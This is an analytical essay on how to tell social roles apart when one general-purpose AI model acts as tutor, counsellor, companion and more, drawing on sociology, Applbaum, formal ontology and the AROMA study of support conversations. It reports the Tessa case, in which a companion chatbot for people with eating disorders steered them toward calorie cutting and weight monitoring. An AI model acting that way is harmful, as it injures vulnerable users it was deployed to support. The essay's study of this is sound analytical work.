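# How to tell one social role from another when a single AI model fills many

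## What a social role is, and four ways of telling roles apart

A social role is a recognised position towards other people that carries expectations, permissions and duties for whoever fills it. Tutor, judge, landlord and grandmother are all roles. A tutor may correct a pupil's work but may not sit the pupil's exam, and the pupil can expect the tutor to be patient. General-purpose AI models now do work that people used to get from others in many separate roles, often within one conversation. Some researchers have proposed that a model's duties should follow from the role it is in, which requires a way to tell where one role ends and another begins. Four obvious criteria are the function performed, the relationship to the person served, the institutional setting, and the way the agent presents itself.

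### Status and role

According to Jacobs (2018), few sociologists in the early decades of the twentieth century thought of people as occupying roles. Jacobs names *The Study of Man* (1936), by the American anthropologist Ralph Linton, as the key text in changing this (online transcription: Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2021). Linton starts from patterns of reciprocal behaviour, such as the one between employer and employee. A *status* is a position in such a pattern. Considered apart from the person who holds it, it is "simply a collection of rights and duties". A *role* is the "dynamic aspect" of a status, and a person performs it by putting those rights and duties into effect. What a position involves also depends on the other positions. Linton's example is the quarterback in football, a position that means nothing in the abstract except in relation to the other positions, though it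 determines where the player lines up and what he does in each play.

One person holds many statuses. Linton's Mr Jones is a citizen, an attorney, a Mason, a Methodist and Mrs Jones's husband, and each of these statuses brings a role with it. So Mr Jones has as many roles as he has statuses. (Linton also allows him a single general role, the sum of all the others, so even here the count depends on what one is counting.)

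The sociologist Robert K. Merton disagreed with Linton on this point in *The Role-Set* (1957). Merton held that a single status brings an array of roles, and he called the relationships a person has because of one status a *role set*. His example is a medical student, who deals with patients, nurses and senior doctors. They expect different things of her, and her relationships with them make up the role set of the status "medical student". She may also be a wife, a mother and a member of a political party. These positions and that of medical student together make up her *status set*.

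Linton would count four roles for her, one for each status. Merton would count at least three at the hospital alone. Both counts are correct, because Linton divides roles by position and Merton divides them again by the people each position relates her to. In everyday speech, people use "role" more loosely, to mean a position together with the conduct expected in it. The opening definition also uses the word this way.

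The expectations that make up a role are normative, meaning they are about how people should behave rather than how they will. Schmid (2016), in *Authentic Role Play*, contrasts a holidaymaker's prediction of good weather with her normative expectation that the hotel staff will be polite. If it rains, her prediction was wrong, but if the staff are rude, they are at fault and she has no reason to drop the expectation.

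Schmid sets out a view on which only persons can be targets of such expectations, which casts doubt on whether a machine could fill a role at all. He adds that to play a role intentionally, an actor must know something of the role, accept it, and relate to it as his own. Whether an AI model does any of this is contested. Formal ontology, which catalogues kinds of things so that different databases can describe them in the same way, requires less. *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024) treats a role as depending largely on what happens outside its bearer. A student who graduates loses that role without any physical change, and even the border between the United States and Canada plays a role in both countries' policies. These weaker requirements are enough for telling roles apart. Suppose an AI tutor does something no tutor should do. The student may complain to the *provider*, the company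 that made the model, or to the *deployer*, the organisation that put it to use in a particular service. In both cases she has to know that the duty was a tutor's duty, and she can know that without settling whether the model accepted it.

### What an agent is assigned and what it does

*AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for classifying what AI systems do when people come to them for emotional support, distinguishes the *prescribed role*, what others expect an actor to do in a position, from the *enacted role*, what the actor does. For example, a teacher's post calls for instruction, but some teachers also become something like a parent to a pupil. Schmid recounts that the sociologist Erving Goffman had drawn much the same distinction between a role in the normative sense and the actual "role performance".

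Ting and colleagues describe a harmful case in which a chatbot's assigned role differed from the role it played. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association deployed a chatbot called Tessa as a supportive companion for people coping with eating disorders. Tessa steered users towards cutting calories and monitoring their weight, as a weight-loss coach would. Several users found this harmful, and Tessa eventually went offline. Tessa was a companion by assignment and a weight-loss coach by conduct, and describing the failure requires both roles. Someone who knew only the assignment could tell that Tessa had done its job badly, but not which job it had done instead, while someone who knew only the conduct could not tell that it departed from the assignment.

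Deployers usually prescribe a role in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Ting and colleagues object that this sets the role only at the start and gives no guidance from turn to turn. *Interaction Readiness* (2026), a framework for building and evaluating agents in human roles, similarly argues that an agent has to keep judging the limits of its authority as the conversation goes on. A tutor, for example, may explain, prompt and correct, but should not automatically complete work that the student will be assessed on.

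The phrase "the same role" has a second ambiguity. *DOLCE* (2023), a description of another formal ontology, gives the example of a school where Mr Potter teaches class 2C until Mrs Bumblebee replaces him. The role of class 2C teacher stays the same while its holder changes. Linton gave a more everyday example: the driver's seat of a car, with its wheel and accelerator, stays the same, though any member of the family may sit in it and drive well or badly. A *role type* is the general role, such as teacher, tutor or driver. A *role occupancy* is one agent's filling of that role, for some person and some period, so Potter and Bumblebee have separate occupancies of the same role type.

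With people, we mostly worry about finding one holder for each post, but a single AI model can tutor a thousand students at the same time. It is then one agent with a thousand occupancies of one type of role. When a student returns a day later, the model may be in the same type of role but a new occupancy, depending on how we count periods.

### Why AI raises the question

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably act on human values. In practice, developers mostly use people's preferences as a proxy for their values. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer.

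*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences cannot be the target for a system that assists someone over time and across many contexts. People's preferences change as they learn, reflect or simply drift. They have gaps where two options are hard to compare, and social norms, some of them oppressive, also shape them. When a person's preferences conflict, as when today's differ from last year's, some further standard has to determine which ones the system should serve. The paper bases that standard on the system's role. A system that serves a person in a particular task or role should meet "the normative ideals or criteria that are appropriate for that role", and the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those criteria. For general-purpose models, the paper proposes the ideal of a good assistant, which is in effect one role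 that covers every use.

They also claim that training already works this way, though it is described differently. The people who compare outputs usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and those are standards for a certain kind of job. They seldom report what they themselves would like as users.

Under this proposal, one must first establish which role the system is in, then find or negotiate the norms for that role, and only then check the system's conduct against them. A mistake in the first step carries through to the last, because a system can comply perfectly with the norms of a role it does not occupy. The first step is trivial for a machine with one use, such as the self-driving cars that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say should follow the rules of the road. It is harder for general-purpose models. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) observes that assistants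 now engage users across "a widening range of roles", and Ting and colleagues note that people treat one system as therapist, coach, friend and informant, and that these roles may blend or drift during a conversation.

Other proposals also depend on telling roles apart. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which describes agents that support a person over time, allows one agent several roles but requires every transition between them to be explicit, so a scheduling assistant should not silently become a behavioural coach, or a friendly companion become a therapist. A designer can announce a transition only if she can tell that one has occurred. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that systems record why a role was activated, which requires deciding what counts as one role.

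*Beyond Chat* (2025) points out that a tutoring system may be a coach, guiding practice, and a curator, summarising outside material, at the same time. A rule that only identifies when one role stops and the next starts doesn't help in this case. We also need a way to tell whether coaching and curating are two roles at all.

Ting and colleagues found that the literature generally describes dimensions along which roles vary, rather than canonical roles such as friend, mentor or parent. The lists of roles that do exist tend to mix several criteria. Mr Jones, for example, is an attorney because the legal system admits him as one, a Mason because he belongs to an organisation, and a husband because of his tie to one particular woman. The list in *ComBodied Agents* also mixes criteria. It defines the coach-like role by what the agent helps the user do (practise skills, keep up motivation) and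 the intimate role by the kind of relationship the agent simulates. Such lists are useful for many purposes, but we cannot use them to decide whether some new stretch of conduct is one role or two.

### Four criteria

To tell roles apart, we need a *criterion of individuation*, a rule for when role A and role B are the same role and when they are two. The four candidate criteria can all take the same form.

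- *Function.* A and B are the same role if and only if they share the same function, meaning the work that the occupant does for the person served.
- *Relationship.* A and B are the same role if and only if they share the same relationship to the person served, meaning the same pattern of what the two parties must and must not do towards each other.
- *Institutional setting.* A and B are the same role if and only if they share the same position in the same institutional setting, meaning the organisation, law or practice that assigns positions to those who act within it.
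- *Self-presentation.* A and B are the same role if and only if they share the same self-presentation, meaning the titles, claims, manner and design by which an agent signals what it is to the person addressed.

(The setting rule has to mention the position as well as the institution. Otherwise a university's lecturers and its counsellors would all be in one role.)

A lecturer explains acids and alkalis to her first-year class in the morning and to her son at the kitchen table in the evening. She has one role by function, since the work is the same. She has two by relationship, because she owes her son things she does not owe her students. She also has two by setting, because teaching the class is part of her university post and teaching her son is not, and two by self-presentation, because she is "Doctor" in the morning and "Mum" in the evening. If she spends the afternoon marking exams,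 she gains another role by function, since marking is different work from explaining, but not by setting, since marking is part of the same post.

As stated, the criteria are rivals. Because each uses "if and only if", only its named feature can split a role or join two roles into one, so anybody who wants to combine the criteria will have to weaken at least some of them. The word "same" also leaves open the *grain* of a criterion, meaning how finely it divides conduct. "Helper" is a coarse description of a function and "asker of open questions" is a fine one, and the function criterion gives very different numbers of roles depending on which kind of description is used. Each criterion compares role types, either as prescribed or as enacted, and these can differ because a deployer can assign one function while the model performs another.

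### The student's conversation

A single invented case lets us compare the criteria on equal terms. One evening, a first-year chemistry student opens a conversation with a general-purpose AI model.

1. She asks for an explanation of a titration problem, in which one finds the concentration of an acid from the amount of alkali needed to neutralise it. The model explains the method.
2. She works the problem herself and sends her answer. The model checks it and points out that she has swapped the two volumes.
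3. She writes that she has not slept and feels hopeless. The model responds with sympathy and asks how long this has been going on.
4. She asks whether she should withdraw from the course. The model goes through the considerations on each side with her.
5. She asks for an email to her lecturer explaining that she has fallen behind. The model drafts it.
6. The next evening she comes back and says that the model is the only one she talks to. The case leaves the model's reply open.

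The conversation has three versions that differ only in their surroundings. The student's words are the same in each, and so are the model's replies in turns 1 to 5.

In the consumer app, the provider offers its model directly to the public, so it is also the deployer. The provider describes the app as an AI assistant for whatever the user needs. Nobody has assigned the model to tutoring or any other specific job.

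The university is the deployer of its tutoring service. It instructs the model to help students with their course material. Students sign in with their university accounts, and the screen is titled "Course tutor". The lecturer who is to receive the email in turn 5 works for the same university.

In the companion app, a company has built a character called Robin on top of the model, with a portrait, a life story and an affectionate way of talking about the user's day. Robin's replies have the same content as those in the other versions. The company markets Robin as someone to talk to, and its instructions do not mention chemistry.

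In all three versions, the model can draw on the first evening's conversation when the student returns, so the break before turn 6 is only a gap in time.

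## What makes a role boundary usable and non-arbitrary

All four criteria will divide the student's conversation somewhere, but so would many bad rules. A rule that a model enters a new role every hour, on the hour, is usable because anyone with a clock can apply it, two judges would never disagree about it, and no company could shift the line to suit itself. But the rule is arbitrary, because nothing the model owes the student changes at nine o'clock, and hours are no better than half-hours. A rule that a model is in whatever role a perfectly informed and impartial judge would assign to it is not arbitrary, and it might put every boundary in the right place, but it is useless because nobody can ask the judge.

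### Five tests

To be usable, a criterion has to run on evidence that somebody has. During the conversation, the model has its instructions, the student's messages and whatever the system has stored from the evening before. An auditor who checks the model's conduct afterwards can also read the deployer's contracts and advertising. Neither can look inside the student's head. If the boundary depended on whether she privately regards the model as a friend, the model could not reliably keep to the duties on each side of it, and the auditor could not fairly fault it for failing. (A criterion that only the auditor can apply is better than nothing, but the model has to act before the auditor arrives.)

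Two judges who apply the criterion to the same evidence should also reach the same answer. If they don't, the student's complaint will succeed or fail depending on who reads it. Researchers can measure this agreement by having several people code the same material independently. But high agreement doesn't show that a boundary is in the right place, as the clock rule illustrates.

A non-arbitrary criterion draws its lines where duties differ, since the point of finding out a model's role was to find out its duties. A line with the same duties on both sides is idle. A missing line is worse, because the model may then carry the permissions of one job into another. There is a threat of circularity here: if we learn the duties from the role, how can we use the duties to check where the role ends? But we know some duties before we have any theory of roles. A tutor may not sit a pupil's exam, and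 a counsellor may not gossip about her clients. We can check a criterion against clear cases like these and then rely on it in unclear ones, much as one checks a thermometer in melting ice before taking a temperature. (If we defined roles by their duties, as Sciaraffa (2011), in *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles*, does in passing, the criterion would pass this test automatically.)

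An interested party should not be able to move a role boundary at will. A deployer may save money if some duty does not apply to its product, and a user may want an answer that a tutor would withhold. Either may legitimately change the model's role by changing the facts. The university, for instance, could turn its tutoring service into a counselling service by having it do different work under different supervision. But it should not be able to shed a duty by changing only the wording of the service's description.

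The last test is whether there is a reason for how finely the criterion divides roles. A rule could draw a line wherever duties differ and still draw many others where they don't, so that asking an open question and asking a closed one became two roles. When the purpose is to find duties, the natural place to stop is where a further division wouldn't change what anyone owes.

### The logic of "same role"

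All of this assumes that a criterion gives coherent answers in the first place, and some natural ones don't. De Clercq and Horsten (2005), in *Closer*, discuss a general form for criteria of identity. Applied to roles, it is:

role(x) = role(y) if and only if R(x, y)

Here x and y are two job descriptions, and R is the condition they must meet to count as the same role. The left side is an identity, and identity is *reflexive* (everything is identical to itself), *symmetric* (if a is identical to b, then b is identical to a) and *transitive* (if a is identical to b, and b to c, then a is identical to c). A relation with all three features is an *equivalence relation*, and it sorts things into groups that never overlap. R must also be an equivalence relation, because the "if and only if" requires both sides to hold of exactly the same pairs.

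Similarity is usually not transitive. In *Approximating Identity Criteria*, Carrara and Gaio give the example of three colour samples. The first may look just like the second, and the second just like the third, while the first and third look different.

The same thing happens with jobs. Suppose we list the tasks that make up three of them:

- Tutor: explain, question, correct, encourage.
- Coach: question, correct, encourage, plan.
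- Counsellor: question, encourage, plan, reflect.

We can measure how similar two jobs are by listing the tasks in each and dividing the number of tasks on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose we count two jobs as the same role when the result is at least 0.5.

| Pair | Shared tasks | All tasks | Similarity | Same role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor and coach | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | Yes |
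| Coach and counsellor | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Tutor and counsellor | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | No |

So the tutor and the coach share a role, and so do the coach and the counsellor, but the tutor and the counsellor do not. If duties follow from roles, the coach has the same duties as each of the other two, so the tutor and the counsellor must also have the same duties, although the rule was supposed to separate them. A threshold of 0.7 would separate all three jobs and a threshold of 0.3 would merge them, but the same problem could arise at either threshold with three other jobs.

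De Clercq and Horsten, building on work by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, look for an equivalence relation that changes the original verdicts as little as possible. One can add matches until the relation is transitive, remove matches, or do some of each, and every reversed verdict counts as a mistake. In their example with five objects, adding matches produces four mistakes, removing them produces three, and doing some of each produces only two, so the mixture is the best option by that count.

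The task lists don't settle where the tutor belongs. We reverse one verdict whether we put tutor, coach and counsellor in one role, group only the tutor with the coach, or group only the coach with the counsellor. Something outside the task lists has to break the tie, and it could be a difference in duties. If tutors and coaches may report a learner's progress to whoever pays for the lessons, but counsellors may not, then the line belongs between coach and counsellor.

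De Clercq and Horsten also want people to be able to grasp the repaired criterion without listing every case it covers. Otherwise, people are unlikely to use it. They allow that a closer fit with the original verdicts may sometimes matter more. But being easy to grasp matters a great deal for a criterion that models and auditors have to apply to new conversations.

The four criteria avoid the problem as they stand. "Has the same function" is transitive as long as each role has exactly one function, and the same is true of the relationship, the position in a setting and the self-presentation. The problem returns if "same" means only "similar enough", or if "has the same function" means only "has some function in common". A counsellor and a tutor both encourage, and a tutor and an exam marker both correct, but the counsellor and the marker may share no function. The second reading is an easy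 mistake to make with a general-purpose model that does several kinds of work at once.

Logic rules out some criteria for telling roles apart, but it doesn't determine how fine the remaining ones should be. For example, we could coherently count two jobs as the same role only if their task lists match exactly, but a tutor would then change roles as soon as she helped a pupil plan his revision.

How finely the tasks are divided also affects the arithmetic. Suppose somebody replaces "encourage" with "praise effort", "reassure" and "celebrate progress", and all three jobs involve all three tasks. The tutor and the counsellor now share four tasks out of eight, which reaches the threshold, and the other two pairs rise to five out of seven. This finer list merges all three jobs into one role, although nobody's conduct has changed. A deployer that wanted its tutor to be free to do a counsellor's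 work could achieve that by rewriting the task list.

Carrara and Gaio recommend fixing two things before anyone repairs a criterion: the set of things to compare and the level of detail. Either choice can change which things match. Two colour samples may look alike from across the room but different close up. Comparing each of them with further samples may also reveal a difference that we missed when we compared only the two. Fixing the level of detail in advance would block the spreadsheet trick, if whoever fixes it has no stake in the result.

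### Renaming an act

Leaving the task list alone and renaming the act is easier still. The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum studied this move in professions whose members work against other people on a client's behalf. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), he imagines two countries. In Badland, people cheat and manipulate one another for their own gain. In Roland, they do each other the same harms, but everyone acts as a trustee for somebody else. For example, Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono and believes that she owes Arista the best price. The people of Roland are proud of their virtue, though Bono is as badly off as he would have been in Badland.

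Applbaum asks how a professional can be obliged to do for a client what would be wrong if she did it for herself. Her promise to the client can't be the answer, because a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force. *Redescription* offers another answer: Comity was not deceiving Bono, she was fulfilling a professional responsibility. Set out in steps, the defence of a lawyer who misleads a court would be:

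1. A practice creates new kinds of action, which exist only because of its rules, as striking out exists only because of the rules of baseball.
2. Only the rules of the practice can be used to judge actions of these kinds.
3. Zealous advocacy is an action of this kind, and the rules of legal practice permit it.
4. So we can't ask whether the lawyer's act would otherwise be wrong, because, in Applbaum's summary of the defence, "There is no otherwise."

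Applbaum objects to the second step. Any action has several true descriptions, and a practice can add a new one without making the old ones false. A lawyer who deliberately causes beliefs she knows to be false is still doing so, even if the practice of law also describes her action another way. We can evaluate an action under any true description, so the ordinary objection to deceiving people still needs an answer. Likewise, being a lawyer does not stop her from being the person who chose to mislead the court.

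Some readers replied that the lawyers' own code forbids dishonesty. Applbaum (1998), in *Are Lawyers Liars?*, answers that the code has already redescribed dishonesty. The American Bar Association's model rules ban dishonesty in general, but their specific provisions cover only false statements about law or material fact. Under an official comment, estimates of price and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. Applbaum concludes that "though lawyers are not Liars®, they might still be liars." A companion company could do the same with a role boundary by defining therapy as the treatment of a diagnosed illness and then promising that Robin never acts as a therapist.

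Applbaum defends what he calls *practice positivism*, the view that the rules of a role are what they are and need not have any moral content. His example is Charles-Henri Sanson, who served as executioner of Paris under Louis XVI and then executed each defeated faction of the Revolution in turn. Sanson's role was real even if a man could perform it well only by being bad. Applbaum rejects the further claim that whatever the rules of a role permit is morally permissible. He thinks institutions ordinarily can't create such permissions, although he allows that fairness among people who willingly benefit from a shared scheme might do so under strict conditions. For an AI model, this means that a deployer's rules may settle which role the deployer has assigned to the model without settling everything the model owes to the user.

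The best reply on behalf of redescription is in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, which reconstruct a debate between Sanson and a critic, Mercier. Mercier asks Sanson only to refuse some of the executions the courts order, not to kill anyone they have spared. Sanson replies that refusing some executions would change the nature of the rest, because he would then be killing only people he had personally condemned, which would make him an assassin for hire. He concludes that he must decide whether the role as a whole is worthy, and not decide again at each execution. The notes trace this thought to John Rawls, who distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action that falls under it.

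The same problem arises when an examiner raises the marks of students she feels sorry for. Every mark then depends partly on her sympathies, including the marks she leaves unchanged.

I think the reply shows that a role description can capture something real. Whether Sanson is an executioner depends on a pattern in his conduct across many cases, and nobody could create that pattern just by renaming one case. The role adds to the older description without making it false. Sanson the executioner still kills people, and when the condemned man is innocent, he kills an innocent man.

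Other philosophers give roles more authority than Applbaum does. Wells (2024), in *Just Doing My Job*, argues that people have good reasons to follow role norms that contribute to functioning social practices, even when morality requires something else. She treats the conflict as genuine, and the moral objection still stands. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, argues that many of these conflicts are between demands of the role itself. For example, a bank may demand that a financial adviser steer clients into high-risk investments. Collins calls this an "imposed" demand, and argues that the role's "fundamental" demands can oblige the adviser to challenge it. If she is right, an employer's current instructions don't cover everything the role requires, or everything morality requires.

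### What formal ontology requires of a role

Practice positivism leaves it to conventions to determine what a role is. Masolo, Vieu and colleagues (2004), in *Social Roles and their Descriptions*, build this idea into formal ontology. Their theory includes roles and also the "descriptions" that define them, meaning the social conventions or contexts behind them. A later paper, Masolo, Guizzardi and colleagues' *Relational Roles and Qua-individuals*, works with two conditions. A role is *relationally dependent*, so its definition has to mention something outside its bearer. It is also *anti-rigid*, which means that the bearer can lose the role and still exist, as a student does on graduating. Their definition of a student is:

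Student(x) if and only if Person(x), and there is some y such that Enrolled(x, y) and University(y)

Each condition rules out some cases. "University that enrols students" has the same logical form as "student", but if a university would cease to be a university on losing its last student, enrolling students is not a role it fills. A developer can temporarily set a model to give short answers, but brevity isn't a role either, because it involves no other party.

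All four criteria are compatible with these conditions, since each involves the person served, the institution, or the person addressed, and not only the agent. But the conditions don't determine how finely to divide roles, because "tutor", "chemistry tutor" and "chemistry tutor on weekday evenings" all satisfy both.

The theory is more useful for counting. In an old puzzle, the airline Alitalia serves a million passengers in a year, and every passenger is a person, yet it serves fewer than a million people because some fly more than once. In a smaller example from Masolo and colleagues, Luc flies twice with Alitalia and once with KLM, while Sam flies once with Alitalia. There are two people and four passengers. To get four, we have to count entities such as Luc-as-passenger on a particular flight, which Masolo and colleagues call *qua-individuals*. These correspond closely to role occupancies.

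### One correct division or several

A caterer loading a meal for each of those passengers needs to count four, while a health official tracing an infection needs to count two. Neither count is more correct, and neither is arbitrary, because the purpose of each count gives a reason for it.

EDM Council's *Ontological research on roles*, a page that collects definitions from several formal ontologies, opens with the computer scientist Frank Loebe's remark that "there is no single kind of roles". Its examples include "student" and "president", but also "symptom" and "residue". De Clercq and Horsten similarly say that everyday criteria of identity are often logically defective yet adequate for our purposes. So a division of roles can be non-arbitrary without being the only correct one, as long as the reason for it fits the purpose it is meant to serve.

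If there are several correct ways to divide roles, interested parties could choose the one that suits them, but their choice wouldn't change what the model owes the user. For example, the university might file the model's reply in turn 3, where the student says that she feels hopeless, under "study support". This could be a sensible category for the university's budget. But Applbaum's argument applies here too: a description that is true for budgeting doesn't make the other descriptions false. The student has still told the model that she feels hopeless, and whatever it owes her as a result doesn't depend on how the university files the reply. A division made for budgeting is therefore the wrong one to use when deciding what the model owes her.

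A model can send only one reply, but it may still fill more than one role at a time. Similarly, Linton's Mr Jones may have to choose between his duties as an attorney and his duties as a husband, but this doesn't show that one of the roles is unreal. He needs a way to settle conflicts between duties, which is a different problem from counting roles.

Even with the purpose fixed, several ways of dividing roles may be equally good. This would be true of the three divisions of tutors', coaches' and counsellors' jobs if no difference in duties favoured one over another. We could then pick one by convention, as countries do with the side of the road. Neither side is better, but everyone in a country has a strong reason to keep to the same one, and drivers may not choose for themselves. The exact position of a role boundary chosen this way would be arbitrary, but little would be lost, since no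 difference in duties depended on it. If the boundary were also public and fixed in advance, no deployer could move it to escape a complaint.

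## Roles distinguished by the function performed

The function criterion defines a role by the kind of work done. Anyone who does a counsellor's work is in a counsellor's role, whatever the deployer calls the service. The criterion's main attraction is that work leaves a record. An auditor with only a transcript of the student's conversation can see that the model explained a titration and later drafted an email, without seeing the deployer's instructions or asking the student what the model is. The same method would catch a case like Tessa's, in which the conduct belonged to a job that nobody had assigned. A deployer also cannot avoid a duty by rewording its advertising, because the transcript stays the same.

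A tutor who explains titration wrongly may teach her pupil nothing, but she is still a tutor, albeit a bad one. "Function" therefore has to mean the work that someone in a role is engaged in, whether done well or badly, rather than what she achieves. An observer can recognise botched work only by working out its purpose, which is sometimes harder to see than the conduct itself.

### How statisticians divide up work

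Labour statisticians sort jobs by function. Their standard scheme is the International Labour Organization's International Standard Classification of Occupations, currently ISCO-08. In its definitions, which the Maldives Ministry of Finance repeats in a national version, a job is a set of tasks and duties "performed, or meant to be performed" by one person, and an occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties have "a high degree of similarity". The first definition covers both enacted and prescribed roles. The second relies on similarity, which is not transitive, as the example of the tutor, the coach and the counsellor showed. ISCO-08 avoids this problem by giving each job one place in a tree of groups. Being in the same group is an equivalence relation at any one level of the tree, because the classifiers have decided where each group ends.

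The number of roles depends on the level of classification. According to TSO's *International standard classification of occupations 2008*, the publisher's description of the scheme, the lowest level has 436 unit groups. These combine into 130 minor groups, then 43 sub-major groups, then 10 major groups, according to the level and kind of skill the jobs require. Skill means the ability to carry out a job's tasks, so the scheme still sorts jobs by the work done. At the top level, teachers, doctors and lawyers are all "professionals".

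Whether a tutor changes roles when she starts advising a pupil about which course to choose depends on the level of classification. World Of Taxonomy's *Teaching Professionals Not Elsewhere Classified* places both private tuition in most subjects and educational counselling for students in unit group 2359, so at that level her role stays the same. Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 2359* goes one level further down and lists twelve occupations within the group, with separate entries for tutor, academic advisor and educational counsellor, so at that level she has changed roles.

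Other schemes differ in more than how finely they divide the same hierarchy. World Of Taxonomy's *ISCO-08 2359 to SOC 2018* matches the unit group to three groups in the American classification, one for educational, guidance and career counsellors and two for other teaching and library staff. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' draft *259 Miscellaneous Education Professionals* (2026) lists academic tutors separately from education advisers. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, lists the tasks within each occupation.

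These schemes exist to make employment figures comparable. A statistician has no particular reason to draw a line where duties change, so we can't use one of these levels to determine what a tutor owes her pupil.

### Classifying conversations turn by turn

AROMA classifies the roles enacted in conversation at a much finer grain. Ting and colleagues assembled 7,515 support conversations from 13 datasets in English, Chinese and Japanese, and cut them into 99,872 three-turn segments, in which the person seeking support writes, the supporter replies, and the seeker responds. The supporter is a human in some datasets and an AI model in others, and in still others AI models play both parts.

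The conversations come from counselling, motivational interviewing and peer support. In motivational interviewing, the supporter helps someone who is unsure about changing a habit put their own reasons into words. In peer support, supporters draw on their own experience of similar trouble.

Each reply gets two labels. The first, *orientation*, describes how the supporter responds to what the seeker has just said. It has four values, which the researchers made by merging the twelve helping skills in Clara Hill's model. The second, *support type*, is nurturant if the reply attends to feelings or self-worth, and action-facilitating if it provides knowledge, options or resources. Combining the two labels gives eight "role states".

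| Orientation | Nurturant | Action-facilitating |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Exploring | Suggesting |
| Repeating back | Reflecting | Formulating |
| Acknowledgement | Affirming | Relating |
| Advising | Reframing | Directing |

Coders use one test in the coding rules to tell acknowledgement from repeating back. They replace the seeker's details with unrelated ones and check whether the reply still makes sense. If it does, as "That takes courage" would, the reply is acknowledgement; otherwise, it is repeating something back.

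Two people independently coded 100 new segments and agreed on the orientation of 79 per cent of them. Ting and colleagues report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.713. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures imply that the coders would have agreed about 27 per cent of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was roughly 71 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is respectable for judgements about conversation.

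The labels for support type are less reliable. The coders agreed 81 per cent of the time, but about 83 per cent of replies are nurturant, so two people guessing at those rates would agree about 72 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.333. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided categories and comes to 0.740. That preference is defensible, but the coders had few action-facilitating replies on which to test their agreement. A role state also depends on both labels, so if disagreements about one are unrelated to disagreements about the other, the coders would assign the same role state only about 64 per cent of the time.

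An AI model, DeepSeek-V3, then labelled the full corpus. Its kappa for orientation was 0.734 on the 79 segments where the two human coders had agreed, which were presumably the easier ones. On all 100 segments, its kappa was 0.686 with one coder and 0.587 with the other.

AI replies often do several things at once, such as reflecting a feeling, praising the seeker and asking a question. The coders classify such a reply by its main function, and in doubtful cases they look at what the seeker does next. A reply that restates the seeker's problem and also asks a question counts as asking if she answers the question, and as repeating back if she confirms the restatement. An auditor can apply this rule afterwards, but the model has to write its reply before the seeker responds, so it can't always predict which role state it is about to enter.

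### Roles, or moves within a role?

If role states were roles, we would expect a counsellor and a peer supporter to be in different ones most of the time. Ting and colleagues tested how well the setting predicts the role state, using 10,912 segments in which both parties were human. The model's McFadden R² was 0.071. This statistic compares how well a model fits the data with and without the predictor:

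R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the setting / log-likelihood without it)

This statistic is 0 if knowing the setting doesn't help predict the role state and 1 if it makes prediction perfect. It is not a share of variance, and it is usually lower than the R² of ordinary regression, so 0.071 is low but not as bad as it may look. Calculated from the published statistics, the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the actual role state, over all segments, rises from about 21 per cent to about 24 per cent when the setting is known.

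The three settings differ in their mix of replies. Affirming makes up 42 per cent of peer supporters' replies but only 14 per cent of counsellors'. Exploring makes up 49 per cent of replies in counselling, 36 per cent in motivational interviewing and 28 per cent in peer support. Because exploring is common in all three, a listener can infer little from one exploring reply about which kind of supporter she is hearing. If the three settings are equally likely to begin with, hearing one exploring reply should raise her estimate of the chance that it came from counselling from 33 to 43 per cent. After fifty replies, she could be fairly confident. The useful evidence is therefore the mix of role states over a whole conversation, which the researchers call a "role signature". They also define a support role as a pattern of behaviour over the course of a conversation.

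The rate of switching also suggests that a change of function is not necessarily a change of role. In conversations between humans, the role state changed in 62 per cent of consecutive pairs of segments. At that rate, a counsellor who gives twenty replies would change about twelve times. But she owes her client confidentiality throughout, whether she is asking or reflecting. If each change were a change of role, nearly all the boundaries between roles would make no difference to what she owes. It is much more natural to say that she changed what she was doing a dozen times within one role.

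In their last experiment, Ting and colleagues in effect treat role states as moves within a role. Before each of a model's replies, a program picked a role state, based on how likely human supporters are to switch from one state to another, and told the model to produce it. In simulated conversations, this brought the model's mix of role states closer to the human mix, reducing a standard measure of the difference by 70 to 85 per cent compared with an ordinary system prompt. In the counselling version, the standing instructions assigned the model the role of professional counsellor throughout, so the program changed its moves but not its assigned role.

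In human-AI conversations, the role state changed between only 36 per cent of consecutive pairs. Exploring followed exploring 71.5 per cent of the time, against 45.8 per cent in conversations between humans. If role states are moves, the low rate of change means that AI models have a narrower repertoire than people, not that they keep to their roles better.

Even that reading needs care, because the label "human-AI" covers both conversations where the AI is the supporter and conversations where it is the seeker. The largest human-AI dataset, PsyDial-LLM, has 24,226 segments, about 83 per cent of all human-AI segments in the corpus. Human counsellors gave the replies, and a language model rewrote the clients' side to protect their privacy. Ting and colleagues note this reversal under their list of datasets. Their main comparison of human and AI supporters can account for it, because it records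 separately who is supporting and who is seeking, but the switching rates compare whole types of conversation. The researchers don't say whether these rates come from the full corpus or from the sample used for the regressions, which takes at most 2,000 segments from any dataset.

Most of the supporters behind the 36 per cent figure would be human in the full corpus, while about a third of the segments would have human supporters in the capped sample. If those people switched as often as humans elsewhere, the AI supporters must have switched in only about 23 per cent of pairs. So the real gap between human and AI supporters could be wider than the published one, or it could largely reflect one unusual dataset. This doesn't affect the case for calling role states "moves", which depends on the figure for human conversations.

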